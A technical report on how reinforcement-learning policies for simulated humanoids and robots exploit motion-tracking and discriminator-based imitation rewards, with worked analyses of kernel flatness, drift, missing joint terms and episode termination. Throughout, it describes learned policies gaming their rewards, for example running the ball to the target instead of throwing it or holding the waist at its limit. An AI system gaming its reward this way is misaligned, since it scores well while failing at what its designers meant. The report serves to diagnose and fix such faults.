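# How control policies exploit learned style discriminators and motion-tracking rewards

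## How simulated bodies are trained to imitate recorded motion

Animators and roboticists now use similar methods to teach simulated bodies to move. They build a model of a human, an animal or a machine in a physics simulator, and a neural network learns by trial and error to drive its joints. Since the late 2010s, they have often given the network recorded motion to imitate, because networks trained without recordings tend to complete the task with movements that look unnatural.

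Training a simulated body to imitate recorded motion requires a reward, a score updated many times a second that measures how closely the body resembles the recording. Training raises this score by any available means, including ones the designers did not intend. The body may neglect a joint that counts for little in the score, slide its feet across the floor, or repeat a few easy clips from a large collection. In this report, exploitation means behaviour that scores well on the reward but fails at what the designers wanted the reward to measure. Machine-learning researchers more broadly call it reward hacking or specification gaming.

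### The simulator, the policy and the reward

A physics simulator is a program that computes how rigid links, joined like bones, move under gravity, contact with the ground and the torques at their joints. It advances in very small time steps. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018), the starting point for most current methods, used 1,200 steps a second. Its humanoid had 13 links, weighed 45 kg and stood 1.62 m tall.

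The network that drives the body is the policy. Thirty times a second this one took in 197 numbers, which gave the positions, rotations and velocities of the links and how far the recording had run. It put out 36 numbers, which set a target angle for every joint. The policy did not choose torques directly. At each joint a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which behaves much like a damped spring, turned the target into a torque:

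torque = k₁ × (target angle − actual angle) − k₂ × joint velocity

The constants k₁ and k₂ set the stiffness and the damping. A joint may not reach its target, because gravity, contact with the ground and the weight of the other limbs also act on it. A recorded clip contains poses but no torques, so giving its joint angles to the controllers as targets does not guarantee that the body will follow the clip or even stay upright. The policy therefore has to learn which targets produce the motion.

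What guides that discovery is the reward, a single number that a formula computes after every action. An episode is one run of the simulation, from a starting pose to a time limit or a fall, and its discounted return adds up the rewards so that later ones count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It runs the current policy with some random variation in its actions, compares the return after each action with a second network's prediction, and makes the actions that led to higher returns than predicted more likely. PPO also limits the size of each update so that one batch of experience doesn't change the policy too much.

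In 2018, a simulated body needed about 61 million samples of experience to learn a walk and 72 million to learn a backflip, and a single skill often took several days of computing. Graphics processors have since shortened training. *Terrain-as-Mimic* (2026) runs 8,192 simulated environments in parallel, and *ZEST* (Sleiman, Li and colleagues, 2026) needed about ten hours per skill on a single chip. With this much trial and error, training is likely to expose any gap in the reward formula.

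### Why recordings came into use

The simplest reward, called the task reward, is given only for doing the job, such as moving forward or hitting a target. It does not specify how the body should move. Policies trained on forward progress or a commanded speed often flail their limbs or walk with a lopsided gait. Designers tried adding penalties for effort and hard impacts, but Peng and colleagues observed that such terms take considerable insight to write and often bring only modest improvement.

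Their throwing task shows what can go wrong without an imitation reward. The simulator fixed a ball to the character's hand and released it at a set moment, and a target hung 2.5 to 3.5 m away. The task reward rose as the ball came nearer to the target and reached its maximum on a hit. One policy trained on this reward and a second reward for resembling a recorded baseball pitch. It threw the ball and hit the target in 75% of 100 trials. Another policy trained on the task reward alone and hit the target in 93%, but it ran towards the target with the ball instead of throwing it.

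The running policy has the higher hit rate, and the formula gives the same reward for a hit however the ball arrives. The designers wanted a throw, but their reward specified only its result. Adding the recording specified the motion too, and lowered the hit rate by 18 percentage points. Imitation alone was not enough either, since a policy trained only to reproduce the pitch hit the target in 5% of trials.

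An imitation reward can also improve task performance. In a related task, the character had to strike a target with a spinning kick. The policy trained with both rewards succeeded in 99% of trials, compared with 55% for the task reward alone and 19% for the imitation reward alone. Combining the rewards probably helped because the recorded kick already brings the foot to about the right height, which random variation would rarely do.

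Sleiman and colleagues, who work with Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid, warn that robot policies trained without motion data can also exploit the reward and move in unnatural or overly aggressive ways. When trained to follow recordings of people, their Atlas rolled each foot from heel to toe, nearly straightened its knees and set its feet down quietly. They consider these features extremely hard to obtain by adding reward terms.

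### Two ways to score resemblance

DeepMimic (2018) uses a tracking reward, a hand-written score of how closely the simulated body matches a recorded clip at each moment. The score compares joint rotations, joint velocities, the positions of the hands and feet, and the centre of mass. Each comparison gives a value between 0 and 1 that falls as the error grows, and the reward is the weighted sum of these values. The humanoid learned 24 skills with this same formula, from walking to a headspin, each from a clip of a few seconds.

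Peng and colleagues acknowledged limitations of tracking. The clip advances at a fixed rate, so a character that stumbles cannot take extra time to recover before rejoining the motion. The designer also has to define the similarity measure and choose its weights carefully. With a large collection of motions, the system must also select which clip the body should follow. Systems that handled many clips often used a separate motion planner, whose quality then limited how well the character could perform its task.

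Three years later, *AMP* (adversarial motion priors; Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to avoid choosing a clip. It replaced the hand-written comparison with a second neural network, the discriminator, which takes two consecutive states of a body and learns to score transitions from the recordings high and transitions from the policy low. The policy's style reward comes from that score, so the policy gets more reward for transitions that score like recorded ones. The two networks train together, and as the policy improves, the discriminator has to detect subtler differences.

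The approach adapts generative adversarial imitation learning, a technique from 2016. Earlier uses of it on full-body motion were unstable, and the results looked clearly worse than tracking. The 2021 system made several changes to stabilize training and came close to tracking in quality, without needing clip labels, a clock or a planner. A character on an obstacle course received a task reward for moving forward and a style reward for resembling any of the recordings, and it could run, jump or roll as the ground required. Peng and colleagues describe the task reward as the "what" and the style reward as the "how".

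This freedom has a drawback, which *FMP* (Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with tennis: a well-formed swing at the wrong time is natural but misses the ball. A tracking reward would penalize the swing's timing, whereas a style score has no particular moment to compare it with. A tracking reward is also easier for a designer to check, because the designer can read each term and see what is missing. A discriminator's standards are encoded in network weights and shift during training.

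### Where each is in use

Bora, an independent researcher, writes in *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026) that tracking rewards and adversarial motion priors "remain the basis of humanoid skill learning". Recent work supports this and tends to use the two methods for different purposes.

Tracking is the usual choice when the goal is to reproduce a particular movement. According to *OmniRetarget* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a dominant paradigm for humanoid robots is to fit human motion to the robot's proportions and then train a policy to follow the result. Sleiman and colleagues used tracking to train an army crawl and a short breakdance on Atlas, a climb onto a box on the smaller Unitree G1, and continuous backflips on the four-legged Spot. The form of the reward has changed little since 2018. *Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Stochastic Motion Tokenization* (2026) still adds up separate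 terms for joints, body positions and velocities.

Policies now rarely fall in the easier tests. In simulation without pushes, every policy in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) completed all 1,024 test motions without falling, so the policies could be compared only by the size of their tracking errors.

Style rewards are used mostly when a command defines the task and no single clip fits it, especially in walking. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses 127 clips of people walking as its style reference, and *DAMP* (2026) also adds a style reward to a task reward for humanoid locomotion. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a new method for keeping a walking humanoid on its feet after a shove, and AMP was the strongest of the older methods in the comparison.

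Some methods cross this boundary. *Track-and-Complete* (2026) starts from a video of a person failing at a task. Its policy tracks the usable first part of the attempt, then the tracking reward fades out and the task reward guides the robot through the rest. A newer group of methods, including one by Cheng and colleagues, first trains a generative model on the recordings and then derives the reward from that model.

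### Four failures that look alike

A robot can move wrongly for at least four reasons, and a video of the movement does not show which one is responsible. Later sections cover these reasons separately because each needs a different fix.

Exploitation occurs when a fault in the reward lets a policy score highly for the wrong behaviour. Bora gives an example from a simulated humanoid on rough terrain. The reward was missing its penalty on waist rotation, and the robot kept its waist turned to the 45° limit on every step. This policy earned an average reward of 27.4 and fell in 2.8% of cases, compared with 25.7 and 5.3% for a corrected policy. The two policies were trained with different waist terms, so the gap in reward means little by itself, and the results come from a single training run. Nothing in the training log indicated a fault. More training would not have straightened the waist,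 because no part of the reward favoured a straight one.

Training can get stuck in a local optimum, where a policy scores low and small changes do not lead to the better policy that exists for the same body, clip and reward. Peng and colleagues saw this when they let episodes continue after a fall. Characters could learn to lie on the ground and mime the motion. Ending episodes at a fall helped without any change to the tracking formula. On the same evaluation, a backflip policy trained this way reached 0.791 of the maximum return, while one trained without the cut-off reached 0.379.

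An infeasible reference is a clip that no policy could reproduce on the given body. Bora designed a motion by hand in which the humanoid lifts one leg. Every joint stayed within its limits, but in the lifted pose the centre of mass was 0.21 m to the side of the supporting foot, so the body would tip over. Seven changes to the reward, the starting states and the exploration each moved the quantity they targeted, but none got the robot to stand on one leg. There was no better policy to find, but an observer might well have diagnosed a local optimum and kept training.

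A policy can also copy faults from the data by accurately following a clip that is wrong. *The Last Mile to Production Readiness* (2026) describes typical motion capture errors, such as bodies that seem to float, limbs that pass through each other and planted feet that slide. A tracking reward encourages the policy to reproduce a slide just like any other movement in the clip. *KinTwin* (2025), which trains biomechanical models to reproduce movement filmed without markers, reports that the capture system is off by about 10 to 15 mm. This error can put the toe below the floor as the leg swings forward, and a policy that follows such a path may trip where the person did not.

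*Retargeting Matters* (Araújo, Ze and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the data cause failures by using the same training procedure on four versions of the same human motions, each fitted to the Unitree G1 by a different method. For two dances of about two minutes, one method had sunk parts of the body into the ground, by 60 cm in one case, and policies trained on its output completed none of 100 trials. Policies trained on the other three versions completed 99 or 100, so the references made the difference. The categories overlap here, since no body could exactly follow a reference with a 60 cm error.

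The score helps to tell the four apart, but it isn't enough on its own. The maximum return is often unreachable. In the throwing task, for example, the ball would have to arrive at the target instantly. A simulated Atlas reached only 0.477 of the maximum on a spinning kick, but Peng and colleagues judged that its motions closely resembled the clips. A rising score can also mislead. In *MimicX*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a kung fu policy further with adjusted supervision, and in one attempt its reward rose from 0.571 to 0.628. But in repeated tests, the new policy first failed at step 677, while the old one had lasted until step 879.

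## Exponential tracking rewards and the errors they leave unpunished

The tracking reward that Peng and colleagues wrote for DeepMimic adds four terms, each with a fixed weight:

reward = 0.65 × pose + 0.10 × velocity + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.10 × centre of mass

Every term has the same form, called an exponential kernel: exp(−k × squared error). Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and the constant k sets how fast the term falls. An error of zero gives exactly 1, and larger errors give values closer and closer to 0. The four terms are:

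- pose = exp(−2 × sum of squared errors in joint rotation)
- velocity = exp(−0.1 × sum of squared errors in joint velocity)
- hands and feet = exp(−40 × sum of squared errors in their positions)
- centre of mass = exp(−10 × squared error in its position)

Rotations are in radians (one radian is about 57°), joint velocities in radians per second, and positions in metres. The constants differ largely because the units differ, since half a radian is a moderate error for a joint and half a metre is a huge error for a foot.

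The exponential puts radians and metres on one scale and limits how far a single bad measurement can lower the total. It also keeps the tracking reward positive, so a policy cannot raise its return by falling over to avoid further negative rewards. But it barely penalizes some errors.

### Flat at both ends

PPO compares the returns of slightly different actions, so an error matters in training only if reducing it changes the reward noticeably. The slope of the kernel is −2k × error × exp(−k × squared error). It is zero when the error is zero, steepest when the error equals 1/√(2k), and approaches zero again as the error grows further. The steepest point is at 0.11 m for a hand or foot, 0.22 m for the centre of mass, and half a radian (29°) for a single joint.

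The table works this out for one foot in the wrong place, with both hands and the other foot exactly right.

| Foot error | Hands-and-feet term | Total reward lost | Gain from moving the foot 1 cm closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| 0.05 m | 0.90 | 0.014 | 0.0050 |
| 0.10 m | 0.67 | 0.049 | 0.0079 |
| 0.20 m | 0.20 | 0.120 | 0.0051 |
| 0.30 m | 0.03 | 0.146 | 0.0011 |
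| 0.50 m | 0.00 | 0.150 | less than 0.00001 |

At an error of 0.2 m, the term drops to 0.20 and the policy loses 0.12 of the total reward. At 0.3 m it loses 0.146. The policy can never lose more than the term's weight of 0.15, so increasing the error beyond 0.3 m lowers the reward by at most another 0.004.

In practice, a misplaced foot also lowers the pose term, because some joint must be at the wrong angle. If a leg 0.8 m long swings rigidly from the hip, an error of 0.2 m at the foot corresponds to a quarter of a radian, which lowers the reward by another 0.08. The pose term is unaffected when only the position of the whole body is wrong. A character that copies every joint angle and velocity perfectly but stands a metre from its position in the clip still receives 0.75, although the terms for its hands, feet and centre of mass contribute nothing. Walking half of the way back would raise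 the reward to 0.758.

The errors also interact, because the formula adds up the squared errors of both hands and both feet inside one exponential. If everything else is right, a hand that is 0.2 m off lowers the reward by 0.12. If a foot is already 0.3 m off, the same hand error lowers it by only another 0.003. A policy that tracks one foot badly therefore gains little reward from placing its hands well. The velocity term has the same problem during fast movements. Five joints that are each off by 3 radians per second bring it down to 0.01, after which errors in the remaining joints barely change it.

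### When a policy gains by giving up a term

A policy that neglects one reward term loses at most that term's weight at each step. Its total reward still increases if neglecting the term raises the other terms, or future rewards, by more than this loss.

Future rewards can easily tip the balance, because a fall usually ends the episode. If a policy earns r at each step and has a probability p of falling at each step, its expected return is

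r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

where γ is the discount factor. Take γ = 0.99, and a policy that tracks perfectly until it falls, with a 1% chance of falling at each step. Its expected return is 50. Now suppose it stops matching the hands and feet and uses its arms for balance, which halves the risk of a fall. It earns 0.85 per step instead of 1, but its expected return rises to 57. Even a reduction from 1% to 0.7% would be enough to break even.

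This is exploitation in the strict sense, since the worse imitation has the higher return. The kernel's flatness at large errors can also cause a different problem, where the policy gets stuck in a local optimum. A policy might increase its return by bringing a foot back from half a metre away, but the first few centimetres of correction add almost no reward, so training may never find the improvement. A wider kernel could help it escape without any change to the reward weights.

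The total score doesn't show where the tracking errors are. In Peng and colleagues' results, the humanoid's kick reached 0.854 of the maximum return. Small errors spread over the whole body could produce that score, but a policy that matched everything perfectly except the hands and feet would score almost the same, 0.85. A designer has to log each reward term separately to tell the two cases apart.

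### Small errors and slow drift

The flat region near zero error becomes a problem when another part of the reward, however weak, favours a small error over exact tracking.

Bora gives a short proof of this for a robot that should stand still. Let v be the speed at which the robot drifts forward, and let g(v) stand for every other effect of drifting on the return. For example, a robot may find it easier to balance while stepping slightly forward than while standing. The total is

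exp(−v²/σ²) + g(v)

where σ is the width of the kernel, another way of writing its constant, with k = 1/σ². At v = 0 the slope of the kernel is zero. If g rises at all as the robot starts to move, then the total rises too, and standing still cannot be the best policy.

The proof guarantees some drift but not how much. When the incentive to drift is weak, the speed that maximizes reward is roughly the slope of g times σ²/2, so the robot drifts slowly. Bora used a width σ of 0.5 m/s, and at a drift of 0.2 m/s the kernel still gives 0.85 of its maximum. With a kernel weight of 1, drifting would have to add reward at a rate of about 1.4 per m/s to hold the robot at that speed.

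The policy trained with the kernel alone crept forward whenever the commanded speed was zero. To correct this, Bora adds an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the speed instead of its square. Its slope does not vanish at zero, so it can outweigh a weak incentive to drift. If the penalty is λ times the speed and the slope of g at zero is less than λ, standing still becomes at least a local optimum. With an L1 penalty of weight 1.5, applied only when the commanded speed was zero, the measured drift was 0.01 to 0.04 m/s. Bora does not report how fast the earlier policy moved, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

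These results come from one author, Bora, and one robot that exists only in simulation. It is a humanoid 1.91 m tall and weighing 69.35 kg, which Bora built from a computer design of its parts. The policy drives 11 joints, five in each leg and one that turns the waist, while separate controllers move the arms and neck. Bora trained it in four successive stages on a single laptop, over about 14 hours and 660 million samples, and did not repeat the training with other random seeds. The proof does not depend on these details, but they limit the evidence that an L1 cost would work as well on other robots.

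Drift matters for motion imitation too, because several recent rewards leave out the body's absolute position. The reward in *MAPO* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares link positions only relative to the pelvis. Its term most sensitive to drift compares link velocities, with a kernel 1 m/s wide. A robot whose whole body moves 0.1 m/s too fast loses 1% of that term, or 0.04% of the maximum tracking reward, although it is a metre out of place after ten seconds.

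Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report*, also switch off the reward for absolute position, but they end the episode if the pelvis strays more than 0.25 m from the reference. They add a term for the velocity error relative to the reference speed, so slow drift lowers the reward more when the reference is nearly still. The termination rule strongly discourages the policy from straying beyond 0.25 m, but no term rewards it for staying closer.

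### Joints that no term covers

A joint can also be missing from the reward altogether. Bora's humanoid kept its waist turned to the limit after Bora removed the waist penalty for training on rough terrain. Bora removed the penalty because it came from a configuration for a robot that turns at the hips.

The waist joint went to its limit because the reward had no term for its angle. The angle affected the return only through side effects, such as slightly easier balance. If those side effects keep improving as the waist turns, the return is highest at the joint's limit. Even a side effect too weak for a designer to notice would be enough, because nothing in the reward opposes it.

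A penalty on the squared distance from the centre prevents this if it is strong enough, but like the exponential kernel, it changes little near zero, so the waist will settle slightly off centre, at the angle where the penalty balances the side effect. In the final version, Bora instead gave the policy a target waist angle of up to 0.7 radians (40°) to either side, set to zero half of the time, and a higher reward the closer the waist was to that target. At the end of the four stages, the average waist error was between 0.057 and 0.067 radians, or about 3 to 4°.

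Leaving an error unpenalized can also be sensible. *KinTwin* does not penalize errors in pelvis height because the floors in the simulator and the motion capture room may not match exactly. A penalty would push the policy to reproduce any calibration error.

### Multiplying the terms

If a policy can increase its total reward by neglecting one term, an obvious remedy is to multiply the terms instead of adding them, so that the total is close to 0 whenever any one term is. With the other terms at 1, a foot 0.2 m off would reduce the product of the four DeepMimic terms to 0.20, compared with 0.88 for the sum. No gain in the other terms could make up for tracking the hands and feet poorly.

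A product of exponentials is the same thing as one exponential of the added-up errors, so this reward would be

exp(−(2 × pose errors + 0.1 × velocity errors + 40 × hand and foot errors + 10 × centre-of-mass error))

with every error squared as before. The weights disappear, and only the constants decide how much each error matters. DeepMimic already does this within each term. Its pose term is the product of one kernel for every joint, which is why a large error in one place makes other errors in the same term so cheap.

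Multiplying all four terms extends that effect to the whole body, and it is most harmful early in training, when every error is large. For example, an untrained policy might have squared joint errors that add up to 1, squared velocity errors that add up to 20, and both hands, both feet and the centre of mass each 0.2 m off. Its reward would be 0.17 if the terms are summed and 0.00002 if they are multiplied. If the policy then halves its squared joint errors, the sum rises by 0.15, while the product rises only to 0.00006, a change that random variation in the reward would easily hide. Near perfect tracking, the product is as flat as the sum, so it doesn't correct drift either.

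A designer could add the reward terms at first and multiply them once the errors are small, or begin each episode close to the reference so that the errors start small. Published comparisons offer little guidance on these options. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* tested six other design choices on the Unitree G1 humanoid and kept the reward the same. Most current systems add the terms. *GPC* (2026), which trains a general motion controller for simulated characters, adds five, with weights of 0.5 for joint positions, 0.3 for joint rotations, 0.2 for body height and 0.1 for each of two velocity terms. As in DeepMimic, a policy loses the least reward by neglecting a velocity term.

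### Changing the shape of the kernel

*KinTwin* still sums the tracking terms, but it penalizes squared errors directly instead of passing them through an exponential. The slope of a squared error grows with the error, so the policy gains more per centimetre of correction when a foot is 0.5 m from its target than when it is 0.1 m away. *KinTwin* cites earlier work in which this kind of reward gave more precise tracking.

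Penalizing squared errors directly leaves the reward with no lower bound. When tracking is poor, every further step can bring a negative reward, and a policy that falls early then loses less than one that keeps tracking. *KinTwin* therefore adds a constant reward for every step, large enough to keep the total generally positive. If this constant is too small, falling may still lose less reward, and if it is very large, staying upright matters much more than following the clip. The squared penalty is also nearly flat around zero error, so the policy can still drift slowly from the clip.

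Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *HuMBLE*, combine an exponential with a squared penalty in a controller for walking humanoids, including two versions of Boston Dynamics' Atlas. For each tracked quantity, the reward is a weight times

5 × exp(−error/10) − error²

Their exponential uses the error itself, not its square, so the curve comes to a point at zero, much like Bora's L1 cost, and a tiny error lowers the reward in proportion. For errors below 0.5, this term lowers the reward more than the squared penalty does. For larger errors, the squared penalty lowers it more and keeps getting steeper, so the combined reward isn't flat near zero or at large errors.

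The error in this formula has no physical unit because Zhang and colleagues divide each raw error by the standard deviation of that quantity over the clip. A joint that swings widely therefore gets more tolerance than one that barely moves. An error of 0.1 radians gets a penalty of 0.14 before weighting if the standard deviation is 0.5 radians, and 1.48 if it is 0.1 radians. Dividing by a very small standard deviation could make the reward far too sensitive to small errors in clips where the body hardly moves, so they set a minimum for it.

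The reward is 3.5 out of a maximum of 5 when the error is one standard deviation. It falls to about 0.1 at two standard deviations and −5.3 at three. Like *KinTwin*, the method needs a constant survival reward to offset such negative values. Its policies walk well on three real humanoids, with swinging arms and feet that roll from heel to toe. It is unclear how much the reward formula contributes to this, because the ablations (experiments that change one part of the system at a time) cover only the stages of training and the mix of tasks.

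### Narrow kernels and heavy weights

*MIMIC-MJX* (2025), a system for imitating recorded animal movement, describes a compromise in choosing the kernel width. The kernel should be wide enough that an animal that pauses briefly while the reference moves on does not lose its whole reward within a few frames, but narrow enough that the policy still gains from tracking more accurately. *MIMIC-MJX* sets its widths by rule of thumb.

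Lim and colleagues' policy for the Unitree G1 earns up to 20 for matching the relative positions of the body's links, with a kernel only 0.05 m wide, and up to 1 for each of four other tracking terms. The reward resembles that of BeyondMimic, an earlier tracking system, but the position term is much heavier and sharper. The robot completed deep squats and bows with the sharper term, whereas it tended to stop halfway through them with BeyondMimic's settings.

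A calculation suggests why. The table compares four position terms when every point that the term covers is 0.1 m from its target.

| Position term | Width | Share of maximum reward | Value at 0.1 m | Total reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, hands and feet | 0.16 m | 15% | 0.20 | 12% |
| Chen and colleagues, main body links | 0.3 m | 12% | 0.89 | 1% |
| Chen and colleagues, torso, wrists and ankles | 0.1 m | 25% | 0.37 | 16% |
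| Lim and colleagues, all tracked links | 0.05 m | 83% | 0.02 | 82% |

With a width of 0.3 m, a policy that squats 10 cm too high loses about 1% of its reward through that term and may well regain it through better balance. With Lim and colleagues' settings, it would lose most of its reward. However, the evidence for the change is weak, consisting of pictures without measurements in a paper mainly about training policies with several specialized subnetworks.

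With a weight this heavy, errors in the other four terms reduce the reward only slightly. Each of those terms accounts for about 4% of the maximum reward, compared with at least 10% for every term in DeepMimic. A pelvis orientation error of 0.4 radians (23°) lowers the orientation term by less than 3% of the total. The heavy term also gives almost no guidance when tracking is poor. At an average error of 0.15 m it contributes 0.0025 out of a possible 20, so a policy early in training has to reduce its error by following the four lighter terms.

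Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using a wide and a narrow kernel together. The 0.3 m kernel still has a useful slope when the limbs are far from their targets, and the 0.1 m kernel still rewards further improvement when they are near. The narrow one has twice the weight but covers only five points. Both kernels average the squared errors over their points instead of summing them, which reduces the effect of one bad limb. With one ankle 0.2 m off and the other four points right, the narrow term is still 0.45.

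### Changing the reward during training

No single kernel width suits a whole training run, because tracking errors shrink as the policy improves. For a given error, the reward exp(−error²/σ²) is steepest when the width σ equals the error. DeepMimic's hand and foot kernel has a fixed width of 0.16 m. A 0.3 m kernel would be almost four times as steep for a foot 0.3 m from its target, and a 2 cm kernel would be 23 times as steep for a foot 2 cm away. A kernel that starts wide and narrows as tracking improves could therefore keep the policy learning both early and late in training.

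Such a kernel must be allowed to narrow but never to widen. If its width rose and fell with the error, a policy would earn the same reward for bad tracking as for good. Even with this rule, the kernel can stay wide for the wrong reason, for instance when the clip contains a pose that the body cannot reach. The logged reward also becomes harder to interpret, because it can fall while the tracking improves. An error of 0.1 m gives a reward of 0.89 at a width of 0.3 m, but only 0.02 at a width of 0.05 m.

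MimicX, the method of Liu and colleagues, adjusts tracking weights and kernel widths according to how the policy fails. It runs the current policy several times, finds the earliest point of failure and ranks the body parts and types of error that were worst around it. It then changes the weights within a range of 0 to 10 and the widths within a range of 0.01 to 5, and starts more training episodes near the failure.

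On a broad jump, for example, the initial policy failed after about 40 of the clip's 336 steps. MimicX then started 45% of the practice episodes in the first 82 frames and put more emphasis on the trunk's position and velocity. After 500 updates, the policy completed the jump in every test, and a second stage then focused on the legs, arms and body height.

Over twelve motions, MimicX completed 91.7% of runs, compared with 83.3% after the same amount of further training under BeyondMimic's reward. The whole difference comes from the broad jump. A simpler method that tried two settings chosen in advance also completed the jump and reached 91.7%, which suggests that changing the supervision mattered more than the diagnosis. The diagnosis improved accuracy on some motions. MimicX's average position error on the jump was 5.6 cm, compared with 8.0 cm for the preset settings, but on a side step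 it was 7.1 cm, compared with 5.3 cm.

Because MimicX changes both the reward and the starting points, Liu and colleagues also compared its parts on four motions taken from video. The table shows how many steps a policy lasted before its earliest failure in three tests, averaged over three training runs.

| Motion and length in steps | No changes | More practice near failures | Task-specific tracking supervision | Full MimicX |
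|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis swing, 800 | 322 | no failure | 768 | no failure |
| Football juggling, 455 | 54 | 264 | 360 | 427 |
| Dance, 784 | 193 | 506 | 522 | 341 |
| Kung fu, 1,062 | 98 | 299 | 415 | 196 |

Adjusting the supervision for the task helped on all four motions, and helped more than extra practice on three of them. The full method did best on football but worse than either part alone on the dance and the kung fu. For those two motions, MimicX rejected every candidate and kept its starting policy, because it accepts a new policy only if it lasts at least as long as the old one in every test and does not track noticeably worse. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the full method could choose among three candidates and used repaired reference clips for the same two motions.

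This check is the part most relevant to exploitation, because a system that rewrites its own reward can raise the score without improving the motion. The kung fu policy, for example, earned more reward but failed sooner. A second candidate also earned more reward but failed 190 steps sooner than the original policy. MimicX rejected both because it evaluates candidates by their execution, not their reward. However, the check may also reject a change that would have helped after more training.

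### Learning the weights from the errors

All of these repairs leave someone to choose weights or the rules for changing them. The adversarial differential discriminator (ADD), a method from 2025, hands this job to a neural network. At each moment the system subtracts the simulated body's features from those of the reference, which gives a list of errors. A discriminator then learns to tell the policy's lists from a list of zeros, which is what perfect tracking would produce. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026), which uses ADD to train humanoids to run, jump, fight and dance, gives the reward as

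reward = −log(1 − D)

where D is the discriminator's output, between 0 and 1. It is high when the errors look like zeros. An output of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.9 gives 2.3.

The method particularly discourages the policy from neglecting individual joints. Suppose a policy tracks everything well except the left hand. The entries for that hand then make it easiest to tell the policy's errors from zeros, so the discriminator should come to rely on them, and the policy gains most by correcting the hand. Once it has, the discriminator has to rely on whatever error remains. With a fixed weight of 0.15 for hands and feet, the policy could leave the hand's errors uncorrected indefinitely.

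*Bundled Contact Gradients* uses ADD partly to avoid tuning weights by hand and partly because ADD's reward is differentiable, so the training program can calculate directly how a small change in the motion would affect the reward. This suits a system that already calculates such effects through the simulator.

Like ordinary tracking and unlike AMP, ADD compares the body with the reference at the same moment, so bad timing still counts as an error. But the designer can no longer see how much weight each error gets, and the same error may earn different rewards at different points in training. The designer still chooses which features to compare, and if they leave out the waist, the discriminator has no direct measure of its angle. When the discriminator can easily separate an early policy's errors from zeros, D and the reward are both close to 0, much as the reward is for a product of kernels.

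*MimicKit* (2025), a software framework for motion imitation, compares DeepMimic, AMP and ADD on a simulated humanoid. When episodes were not ended for straying too far from the reference pose, DeepMimic's fixed reward formula had difficulty imitating a wide variety of motions consistently, and ADD could be more consistent. AMP reproduced the general behaviour but tracked poorly. Ending episodes on large pose errors generally made tracking much more accurate and more consistent between training runs, and *MimicKit* now does this by default for DeepMimic and ADD. Ending an episode early penalises large errors even where the kernel is flat, because the policy loses the reward it could have earned in the rest of the episode.

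## Where episodes start and when they are cut off

With the same tracking reward, a simulated character can learn a full backflip or only a small hop, depending on where its training episodes start and what ends them. The starting point determines which parts of the motion the policy can practise, and the ending rule determines how much future reward it loses after a mistake.

### Starting partway through the clip

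If every training episode for a backflip begins at the first frame of the clip, the policy has to learn the motion in order. It can't practise the landing until it can jump and rotate, and until it can land, jumping lowers its return, so PPO makes jumping less likely. Peng and colleagues describe this problem in DeepMimic and add that a policy only gets information about a rewarding state after reaching it. An untrained policy will hardly ever complete a rotation by chance, because small errors at take-off ruin the flip.

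Reference state initialization begins each episode at a random moment of the clip. The simulator sets the body to that frame's pose and velocities, and the policy controls it from there. The backflip clip lasts 1.75 seconds, so if the character spends half a second of it in the air, about 29% of episodes start in mid-air, even at the beginning of training.

Starting episodes partway through a motion can let the policy learn it backwards. The policy first learns to land from episodes that start just before touchdown, where only a few good actions are needed. Once it can land, the value network predicts higher returns from mid-air states, because they now lead to further reward. Take-offs that reach those states then lead to higher returns as well.

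This technique is largely limited to simulation, because a real robot can't be released upside down at the right speed. Its effect can also depend on how the policy controls the joints. A policy's outputs are small at the start of training, so if they set joint angles directly, the controllers pull the body sharply away from the episode's starting pose. Sleiman and colleagues avoid this in ZEST by adding the policy's output to the reference angles, so that an output of zero means following the clip. Removing this feature gave the worst results of all their variants. The size of the effect seems to depend on the system, though. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, using offsets from a fixed posture instead increased errors in body and joint positions by only about 5%.

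### What a fall costs

DeepMimic uses early termination, which ends an episode when the torso or head touches the ground and gives the character no reward for the remaining time. With DeepMimic's discount factor of 0.95, a policy that earns the same reward at every step has a return of about 20 times that reward. If the character falls, it loses the part it has not yet earned.

Without early termination, a character that lies on the ground and imitates the clip's motion keeps earning reward for every joint angle and velocity it matches. Getting up might earn more in the end, but the policy would first have to stop imitating the clip and lose some reward.

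Termination also changes the data the policy learns from. DeepMimic updates its policy after every 4,096 steps, and a 20-second episode has 600 steps. If an untrained character falls after one second and the episode continues, 95% of the data shows the character on the ground, and one batch contains about seven attempts at the skill. Ending the episode at the fall raises that number to about 137. Peng and colleagues point out that without termination the network uses much of its capacity on states from which the character can hardly recover.

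The rule for ending an episode early has to fit the skill. In AMP, Peng and colleagues end an episode when any part of the body except the feet touches the ground, but they switch this off for rolling and for getting up after a fall. A rule that covers only the torso and head lets a character prop itself up on its hands.

### DeepMimic's ablation

Peng and colleagues measured the effect of both techniques on four skills. In the test, every policy started from the same fixed state, and the episode continued after a fall. The table gives the share of the maximum return that each policy achieved.

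| Skill | Both techniques | Without reference starts | Without early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Removing termination cut the return on the three acrobatic skills by more than half. It made almost no difference to walking, probably because a policy soon learns to stay upright while walking and would gain little by staying on the ground.

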